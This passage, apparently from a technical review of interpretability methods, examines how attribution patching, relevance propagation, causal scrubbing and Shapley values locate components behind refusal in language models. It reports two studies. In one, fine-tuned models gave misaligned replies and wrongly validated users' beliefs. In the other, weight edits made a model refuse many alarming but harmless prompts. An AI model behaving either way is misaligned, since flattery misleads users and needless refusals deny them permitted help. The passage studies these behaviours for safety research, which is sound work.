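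Kramár and colleagues also found errors in gradient estimates when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the refusal margin by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is 25% too large, the estimated total is zero. To detect such components, they recompute the estimates, removing one layer's gradient at a time to disrupt the cancellation.

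How much these errors matter depends on the model and the component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The estimates were typically about twice as large as the measured effects and explained only 27% of their variation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that, in GPT-2 on the IOI task, one head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by gradient attribution, which understated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

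Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the second term of the Taylor expansion. They showed that its size depends on the curvature of the whole downstream network, and that the curvature of the component's own activation function barely predicts it. Adding the second term moved the misranked head up to 12th. On the IOI task in Llama-3.1-8B, adding it in five small steps reduced the average error for the five most important components from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. But on a factual task in Gemma-2-9B, the same correction only reduced the error from 60.8% to 56.9%. Even the simplest version takes two backward passes per head, whereas patching the head takes one forward pass, so it is not clear that the correction saves computation when a researcher wants the effect of a single head.

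An approach that takes less computation is to patch a few components and learn from the errors in their gradient estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. Errors for a given component also tended to recur across prompts of the same task, so exact measurements on some prompts could be used to correct the average estimates for new ones. This correction cut the error on factual completion by 75–79%.

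Nanda recommends gradient attribution for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. A researcher can patch the components with the highest estimates and discard any that turn out not to matter. This removes false positives but does not find important components with low estimates, such as a saturated attention head. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

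### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the path from $a$ to $a_0$. For a single component, the estimate is

$$(a_0 - a)\int_0^1 F'\big(a + \alpha(a_0 - a)\big)\,d\alpha = F(a_0) - F(a)$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average gradient along the straight line between the original and replacement activations, multiplied by the change in activation, equals the true effect. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slope at 16 evenly spaced points between 8 and −8 and multiplying by the change of −16 gives −0.999, which is correct to three decimal places.

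However, applying the method to one component at a time saves no time, because 16 gradient calculations take longer than one patched run. Zhang and Wang estimate that using it for every head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion or more parameters, even with only ten points on the path.

The method saves computation when all components move together from their original values to their baselines, because each step then gives a slope for every component. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it this way for inputs such as the pixels of an image. They proved that the scores then add up to the total change in the output, a property they call completeness. Patching effects lack this property, as in the earlier example of two components in series.

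But scores that add up to the total need not match the effects of changing components individually. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. As the inputs move together from the baseline to these values, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit and $x_2$ none. Yet setting either input to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. If refusal required two signals and its strength depended on the weaker one, integrated gradients could give a score of zero to a component whose removal would stop the model from refusing.

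### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation avoids flat slopes by dividing up the output instead of differentiating it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it to show which pixels contributed to an image classifier's decision. The calculation begins with the output score and works backward. At each layer, every unit shares its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used a common version of the rule:

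$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{k} z_{kj}\right)}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a unit with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two units, those units get relevance of about 1.5 and 0.5. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

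*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) adapted this idea to patching. It keeps the factor $(a_0 - a)$ but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. It calculates the coefficient by treating some nonlinear parts of the network as constants, such as the factor that rescales the residual stream. In the sigmoid example, a rule of this kind would use the ratio of output to input, about 1/8, instead of the slope. The estimated change in output when the input goes from 8 to −8 would be −2.0, twice the true value but no longer close to zero.

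The researchers tested both methods on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and measured effects of patching for four of their eight models. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Model | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, relevance | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
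| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

In GPT-2 large, plain gradients were nearly useless for estimating the effects of intervening on MLP outputs, and relevance propagation almost completely fixed the problem. It helped much less in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The task was again choosing between two names.

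A more basic objection is that the rules of relevance propagation are partly a matter of choice. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the method can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, even though the networks' gradients with respect to the inputs are identical. Researchers therefore still need to measure the effect of an intervention to determine whether a given set of rules suits a given model.

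### Latents behind misaligned replies

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) compares gradient attribution with activation differences as ways to find the latents that cause a model to give misaligned replies. OpenAI's sparse autoencoders typically have about two million latents, too many to test individually. The company's earlier method tested only the latents whose activations differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one. The researchers point out that this selection might leave out the most important latents.

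Their alternative starts with two replies that the misaligned model gave to the same prompt, one misaligned ($C$) and one acceptable ($C'$). Let $a_t$ be the model's activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on a reply, which is lower when the reply is more probable. The attribution of that reply to latent $i$ is

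$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This is the first-order formula with the average activation as the baseline. If the value is high, removing the latent's contribution should make the reply less likely. The researchers subtract the acceptable reply's attribution from the misaligned reply's, then average over tokens and prompts.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned in many other ways. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of replies from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences and the 100 with the largest activation differences.

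They checked both lists by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model writes. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model and boosted it in a separate aligned model, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In both tests, more latents from the attribution list than from the other list changed the behavior, and the average change was larger.

This is good evidence that attribution found more useful latents, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of using gradients. The activation difference compares two models, whereas the attribution difference compares two replies from one model. Fine-tuning may have changed many activations that have nothing to do with misalignment, and those changes can fill the list of latents ranked by activation difference. The researchers also measured attribution on the prompt, where only the gradients differ between the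 two replies. The activations there are identical because the model has not yet written either reply, so the researchers could not have used the same tokens to compare the replies by activation. A closer comparison would use activations on the tokens of the replies.

One result favors attribution regardless of this problem. The attribution list also did better at steering the aligned model, even though the researchers had used that model to compile the activation list and not the attribution list.

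The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Boosting it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than boosting any other latent on either list. In ordinary text it responds most strongly to emotionally charged political argument, and boosting it produces aggressive, incendiary replies, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. A grader would probably mark incendiary replies as misaligned whatever had caused the original behavior, so the boosting effect shows that the latent is sufficient to produce bad replies but is weaker evidence of how much it contributes to them without boosting.

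### Seven rankings of weight rows

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026) tested rankings by deleting parts of the model. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one number in its output. The researchers ranked all 1.4 million such rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B by seven methods, then set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero, which should do little damage if the ranking is good. In a separate test, they set the highest-ranked 30% to zero.

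They measured damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The intact model's perplexity was 10.58. The table also shows how stable each ranking was, measured as the rank correlation between scores from 8 text samples and scores from 128.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity without lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without highest-ranked 30% |
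|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Average size of weights | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Size of weights times size of inputs | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Average of the two rankings above | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, but the rows it ranked as dispensable were essential. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so deleting those rows destroyed the model's ability to predict text. The rankings by mean activation and by integrated gradients were negatively correlated (−0.44). A stable ranking shows that the measurement is precise, but it may not measure how much the model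 needs each row.

The gradient-based rankings were far better, but not good enough for pruning at this level. With integrated gradients, perplexity rose ninefold, and average accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 67.1% to 38.3%. The last column is less informative because deleting even a random 30% of rows ruins the model's performance.

### Installing refusal

In the second half of the study, Eswar and colleagues used the same intervention to make models refuse more often. They used gradient-based scores on pairs of harmful and benign prompts to find rows that lowered the refusal margin specifically on the harmful ones. They penalized rows that mattered for ordinary language, then zeroed the highest-scoring rows, usually 0.5–2% of the total for hate and crime. The table shows the results for hate prompts on the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B. The third column covers harmless prompts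 that look harmful, and the last shows accuracy on grade-school math problems.

| Ranking method | Hateful requests refused | Alarming but harmless prompts refused | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 48.8% | 30% | 51.0% |
| Random | 38.4% | 46% | 7.7% |
| Mean activation | 12.4% | 19% | 13.5% |
| Relevance propagation | 82.4% | 78% | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.4% | 81% | 23.6% |
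| Average of the two rankings above | 84.6% | 83% | 25.5% |

The three gradient-based methods raised refusal above 80%, while mean activation reduced it. The researchers tried many settings for each method and reported the one that produced the most refusals within limits on damage, so the rates are somewhat optimistic. Nearby settings usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points of the reported rates, too small a difference to explain the gap between methods.

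To check whether the exact rows mattered or only their layers, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, matching the number in each layer to the rows chosen by relevance propagation. They tested five categories of harm. On hate prompts, zeroing the chosen rows gave a refusal rate of 81.4% in this run, compared with an average of 27.4% for three random sets. On medical prompts, the rates were 76.8% and 0.3%. This is strong evidence that relevance propagation identifies particular rows and not just suitable layers.

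Attribution does not identify a unique set of rows. The researchers compared the top 1% of rows according to relevance propagation and integrated gradients, and found that only 3–6% of the rows on either list were on both. That is more than the roughly 0.5% expected by chance, but the two methods achieved similar results with mostly different rows, which complicates any claim that refusal has a single location. Integrated gradients worked better in nine of ten tests on the two smaller LLaMA models, while each method worked better in half the tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

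Editing the model with the gradient-based methods raised its refusal of alarming but harmless prompts from about 30% to between 57% and 88% across the five categories. On hate prompts, relevance propagation increased refusal of harmful requests by 34 percentage points and refusal of alarming but harmless prompts by 48. The edited model still refused less than 1% of the ordinary benign prompts paired with the hateful ones, so it was not refusing indiscriminately. It seems to have become more sensitive to alarming language without getting much better at recognizing harm.

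For hate and crime, math accuracy fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. Deleting random rows lowered it even more, so removing any rows at all probably causes much of this loss. Medical and legal prompts required larger edits, which reduced math accuracy to zero with relevance propagation.

The measure of refusal is another weakness. The researchers selected rows using the first tokens of typical refusals and judged the replies with a classifier that is sensitive to refusal phrases. A model that had only learned to begin with "Unfortunately" might do well on both. Refusal also rose on a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm, but the researchers used the same classifier there.

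The results are little evidence of what normally produces refusal, because the edit removes rows that promote compliance. In the linear model, such a row resembles the component that responds to harm by making refusal less likely. Deleting it raises the refusal margin but doesn't show which components had been raising it before. Eswar and colleagues accordingly claim that their edits are sufficient to produce refusal, not that the rows are necessary for it. Mean activation failed in this setting because deleting the rows it selected reduced refusal from 48.8% to 12.4%. In a study of which rows refusal depends on, the same result would have counted in its favor, since random deletion caused a smaller drop.

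Mean activation was also at a disadvantage because it scored each row by how active it was, while the gradient-based methods scored each row by how its effect differed between harmful and benign prompts. The study shows that activity alone is a poor guide, but it does not test the difference in means, the correlational score that researchers more often use to study refusal. The difference in means would probably struggle too, because it can show that a row responds to harm but not whether the response encourages refusal or compliance. A direct test would compute activation differences and attributions from the same prompts in the same model, then zero the rows that each method selects.

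## Causal scrubbing as a test of a proposed explanation

Ablation can show that refusal depends on an attention head, but researchers often want to claim more, such as that the head passes on information about whether a request is harmful. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, point out that ablations are better suited to testing which components matter than what information each one processes. Mueller and colleagues add that most studies rely on ad hoc evaluations, which makes techniques hard to compare. Chan and colleagues developed causal scrubbing at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research to test precisely stated explanations by experiment.

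### From a hypothesis to an experiment

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) defines a hypothesis as two graphs and a correspondence between them. One graph describes the model's computation, with arrows showing which components feed into which. The other, called the interpretation, is a simpler computation that people can understand. The correspondence matches each node of the interpretation to a component. According to the hypothesis, unmatched components are unimportant.

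Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results, while component C doesn't matter. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any input.

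The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Choose a random reference input and start at the model's output.
2. For each important component that feeds into the current one, choose a random input on which the interpretation gives that component the same value as on the reference input.
3. Make this the component's new reference input, and repeat the procedure for everything that feeds into that component.
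4. For the unimportant components that feed into the current one, use their activations on a random input.
5. After working back to the model's input, compute forward with the replaced activations and compare the output with the correct answer for the original reference input.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss.

Because of step 3, even the replacement for a single component may combine activations from several inputs. The experiment therefore tests the whole explanation at once, including its claims about how each component gets its information.

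### Recovered loss and the original results

Redwood Research reports how much of the model's performance survives:

$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the researchers randomly reassign the correct answers. A score of 100% means that the replacements did not increase the model's average loss.

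The first test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The researchers believed that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third head checks whether any parenthesis closes before it opens. The table shows how the score fell as they added claims about how the heads do this.

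| Hypothesis | Recovered loss |
|---|---|
| What each of the three heads checks | 93% |
| Also how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| Also how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so the test is harder for them to pass. The test of the last hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

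A score of 72% is lower than a constant guess would get. The loss was 0.0003 for the intact model, 1.22 under the full hypothesis, and 4.30 with shuffled answers. The shuffled loss is very high because the model is confident, and the loss function penalizes confident mistakes heavily. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, equivalent to a score of 87%. The researchers acknowledged that the scrubbed model did worse than this, attributed the result partly to overconfidence, and expected that recalibrating the model's probabilities would make it much better than a constant guess.

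*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a second test, on a language model with two layers of attention. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer records which token came before each token. An induction head in the second layer uses this record to find the token that followed the current one last time, and predicts it again. This account recovered only 35% of the loss. Testing only its three parts would have made it look much more accurate than it was, because separately they recovered 51% for what the induction head searches for, 79% for how it recognizes a match and 90% for what it copies.

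The researchers raised the score to 91% by letting the head match on the last three tokens and by including more of the first layer's heads. A more specific version recovered 86%. These scores can't be compared with those for parentheses, because here 0% was the loss when the induction heads' outputs were taken from unrelated text (0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model).

### Testing whether a head passes on harm or topic

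Suppose the hypothesis is that a head passes on only whether a request is harmful. A researcher has 100 harmful prompts, 90 about chemistry and 10 about money, and 100 harmless prompts, 10 about chemistry and 90 about money. A harm detector would output 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. A topic reader might output 1.25 on chemistry prompts and 0 on the rest. In both cases, the head's mean activation is 1 higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so this difference doesn't show which kind of head it is.

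Suppose the model refuses whenever the head's output is above 0.5. The researcher replaces the head's activation on each harmful chemistry prompt with its activation from a harmful prompt about money. Under the hypothesis, the two activations are equivalent because both requests are harmful. If the head detects harm, its output stays at 1 and the model still refuses all 90 prompts. If it detects the topic of chemistry instead, its output falls to 0 and the model answers all 90.

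If the model still refuses, the result is consistent with the hypothesis, but the model would also refuse if it did not use the head at all. To rule this out, the researcher can insert the activation from a harmless chemistry prompt, as in ordinary activation patching. The table shows the model's response to a harmful chemistry prompt after each replacement.

| Source of the head's activation | Harm detector | Topic reader | Unused head |
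|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt about money | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless prompt about chemistry | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

If the model stops refusing after the first replacement, the head passes on something besides the harm label, and refusal depends on it. That something could be topic, but the prompts may also differ in length or in how serious the harm is. Swapping activations between harmful chemistry prompts would be a useful control. If the model still refuses after those swaps but not after swaps between topics, topic is the likely explanation.

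Seriousness is harder to test because it comes in degrees. Causal scrubbing allows a replacement only when the interpretation gives exactly the same value for both inputs, and few prompts would have identical scores for seriousness. Redwood Research tried a generalized version that allows approximate matches, but had not resolved several conceptual problems with it.

### How false explanations can pass

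The test of the head always took the replacement from another topic. The standard algorithm would instead choose at random from all 100 harmful prompts, 90 of which are about chemistry. If the head were a topic reader, the model would then refuse, on average, 81 of the 90 chemistry prompts and 9 of the 10 about money. The refusal rate would stay at 90%, so the false hypothesis would get a perfect score. Comparing each response with the model's original response would show that, on average, 18 of the 100 had changed.

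Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, found the same kind of cancellation in artificial examples. One program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. Causal scrubbing tests the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter by replacing that number at random. The answer is then exactly right a quarter of the time and 4 too high another quarter, so the average error is still 2. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs. A commenter on their post defended averages, arguing that an explanation of average performance should not have to predict random noise. This defense seems weaker for refusal, where it matters which requests a model declines as well as how many.

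A vague hypothesis can also pass. If one node of the interpretation represents sorting a list, the test can't show which sorting method the model uses. The most extreme hypothesis is that every component passes on the entire input, which allows no replacement that changes anything and so always scores 100%. A high score is informative only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

Adding detail can even raise the score of a flawed hypothesis. In the parenthesis model, one version of the claim about the third head recovered 77% of the loss. The score rose to 84% when the researchers split the head's input into parts and took each part from a different string. Some balanced-looking pieces of input contained a misleading signal that the string was unbalanced. Mixing parts from several strings diluted that signal, so the higher score was not evidence for the more detailed claim.

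Redwood Research describes two other ways causal scrubbing can miss an error in a hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, such as harmful intent and alarming words, the test can't show which one a component responds to. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that encourage compliance, because replacing their activations may increase refusal and hide a decrease caused by replacing others.

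In response, the developers proposed letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis or choose the most damaging replacements it allows. In the parenthesis example, an adversary could require all parts of the head's input to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%. In the refusal example, an adversary could always take the activation from another topic. The developers had not worked out how to combine explanations that divide the model's computation in incompatible ways. One developer later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and preferred to describe it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction is evidence against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can also make correct predictions.

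### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop a more general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a network. The researcher makes the same replacement in both. If the head's activation now comes from a harmless prompt, the algorithm's variable for "harmful" also takes its value from that prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of $N$ replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

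$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network output}_k = \text{algorithm output}_k\right]$$

In the refusal example, the algorithm predicts a refusal for the first replacement and an answer for the second. Its predictions are 100% accurate for the harm detector, 0% for the topic reader and 50% for the unused head. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the interpretation's values unchanged, so under this hypothesis it would omit the replacement that shows the head is unused. A researcher could still show this by testing a second hypothesis, that the head is unimportant, and finding that it also scores 100%.

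Geiger and colleagues classify causal scrubbing as a form of ablation, because it never intervenes on the simple algorithm. But it is stricter than ordinary patching of whole components in one way, because it can use a different activation for each path when a component influences the output along several paths. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each approach accepts some explanations that another rejects.

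### Cost and later use

Following every path separately can require a lot of computation. If each component in a hypothesis depends on all the earlier ones, the number of paths from input to output doubles with every component added. Ten components would give 1,024 paths, and 20 would give more than a million. Redwood Research confirmed that the computation grows exponentially in the worst case, although a hypothesis with few connections takes much less to test.

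Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, wrote in a later comment that few people had built on the method. He thought this was partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. The team had used it on the indirect object identification task, with mediocre results, and they stopped working on interpretability partly because of the method's negative findings. Shlegeris was unsure how to interpret intermediate scores such as 50%, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make a model fail. Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, including one where an existing explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

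*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers statistical tests for proposed circuits, including one for whether every part is needed. In two of the circuits tested, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model. Causal scrubbing does not penalize such unnecessary parts, since listing more connections as important only reduces the number of replacements.

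These applications of causal scrubbing involve toy problems, parentheses, repeated text, and choosing between names. None concerns refusal, so they give little indication of how well a proposed refusal mechanism would score.

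## Redundant components and Shapley-style attribution

Suppose a model has two components, D and E, that both respond to harmful requests, and later layers produce a refusal if either one is active, so refusal is $Y = D \text{ or } E$. Ablating either one changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal, but ablating both stops the model from refusing. A researcher who ablates components one at a time would give both a score of zero and might conclude that neither matters. A difference in means would do better here, since both components are more active on harmful prompts.

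Ablating pairs would reveal D and E, but it would miss three components that can each trigger refusal alone. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

### Causes that single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation. According to the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. A backup component in a network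 is like Billy's rock in the second case, because it has no effect until a researcher ablates the main component.

Mueller argues that a redundant component's effect can be very small if the response levels off, even if effects in a network come in degrees and each component has some measurable effect. Suppose D and E can each raise the refusal margin by 5, but a later layer limits their joint contribution to 5.5. Removing either one then lowers the margin by only 0.5, and a researcher who keeps components with effects above 1 would discard both. Mueller also argues that models may encode some behaviors more redundantly than others. The omissions would then be systematic, which weakens the case for accepting a few missed components when there are so many to search.

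Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of preemption. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one is detectable.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing sufficiency as well as necessity, which can reveal redundant components because supplying either activation alone triggers refusal. Most automated searches test only removal. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and none correctly identified both inputs.

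A greedy search, which removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes, can also give different results depending on the order of testing. If it tests D first, it discards D and E becomes essential, whereas if it tests E first, it discards E and keeps D.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for "or" structures in GPT-2 small by running both tests on connections between components. They labeled a connection "or" if only the sufficiency test detected it, "and" if only the necessity test did, and additive if both did. On the IOI task, the connections into an "or" came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while those into an "and" typically came from components with different functions. Additive connections contributed more to the output than either other type, which fits Mueller's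 expectation. The labels depend on the tests' cutoffs, so some connections labeled "or" may be additive ones that narrowly failed the necessity test.

### Dependence along a chain

Mueller's second point is that causal dependence need not be transitive. In another example from philosophy, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

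Refusal could have the same structure if an early component's effects cancel. Suppose the early component responds to unusual formatting. It lowers the refusal margin directly but raises it by the same amount through a later component. Refusal then depends on the later component, which depends on the early one, but ablating the early one doesn't change the refusal margin.

Researchers who keep only components that affect the final output may be unable to explain how an important component gets its information. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found a latent in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none of the other components the study kept fed into this latent. Mueller repeated the search using the latent's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer. This revealed that latents for particular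 numbers feed latents for lists of numbers, which feed latents for increasing sequences. Researchers could similarly measure what activates a component that triggers refusal, even if some of its inputs have no net effect on the reply.

### Later layers that offset an ablation

Even when no component can fully replace another, later layers often offset part of an ablation's effect, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more to the answer than usual. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered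 it less. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so self-repair does not require training with parts disabled.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

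$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. Some of the repair came from the model's final rescaling rather than from other components. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this might account for 30% of self-repair.

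A recent study suggests that much self-repair is not due to backup components either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models from different families as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values between their activations on a true statement and on its false counterpart. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the ordinary value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the counterpart's value. They proposed that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict follows a straight line:

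$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The contribution of a backup that switches on when the main signal disappears would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. The slope was negative for 52 components, which they call counterweights. They chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

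A counterweight always opposes the main signal, so ablating the signal also removes the opposition. Suppose head A adds 4 to the refusal margin and counterweight C subtracts half of whatever A adds, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating A removes its direct contribution of 4 but lowers the margin by only 2, so self-repair, the difference, is 2. No component has replaced A, and C could never trigger refusal by itself.

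Other work supports the idea that opposition between components is normal. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs during ordinary runs in five of seven model families. The strength of the correction was roughly proportional to the previous layer's output. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so cancellation between adjacent layers cannot fully explain self-repair.

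A model may contain both genuine backups and counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that normally suppress repeated tokens did so less. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so those backup heads seem to react to changes that reach them indirectly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model depended on what the ablated block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

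These studies suggest that a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, although they did not measure refusal. Redundancy or self-repair might explain why Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 prompts after Frank ablated its leading head, but that head may also have mattered little.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate to earn it. To apply it to refusal, we treat components as players. Let $v(S)$ be the refusal rate when the components in a set $S$ work normally and the others are ablated, minus the rate when all of them are ablated. The set $S$ is called a coalition. Imagine switching the components on one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of component $i$ is the average change in the payoff when its turn comes:

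$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $R$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders, and $P_i^R$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in that order.

With two components there are only two orders. In the "or" case, D adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 1/2. In the "and" case, where refusal requires both components, D adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is also 1/2. By symmetry, E gets 1/2 in both cases. Single ablation would give each component 0 in the "or" case and 1 in the "and" case.

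The Shapley value detects the redundant components, but it cannot tell "or" from "and". An interaction term can:

$$I_{DE} = v(\{D,E\}) - v(\{D\}) - v(\{E\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

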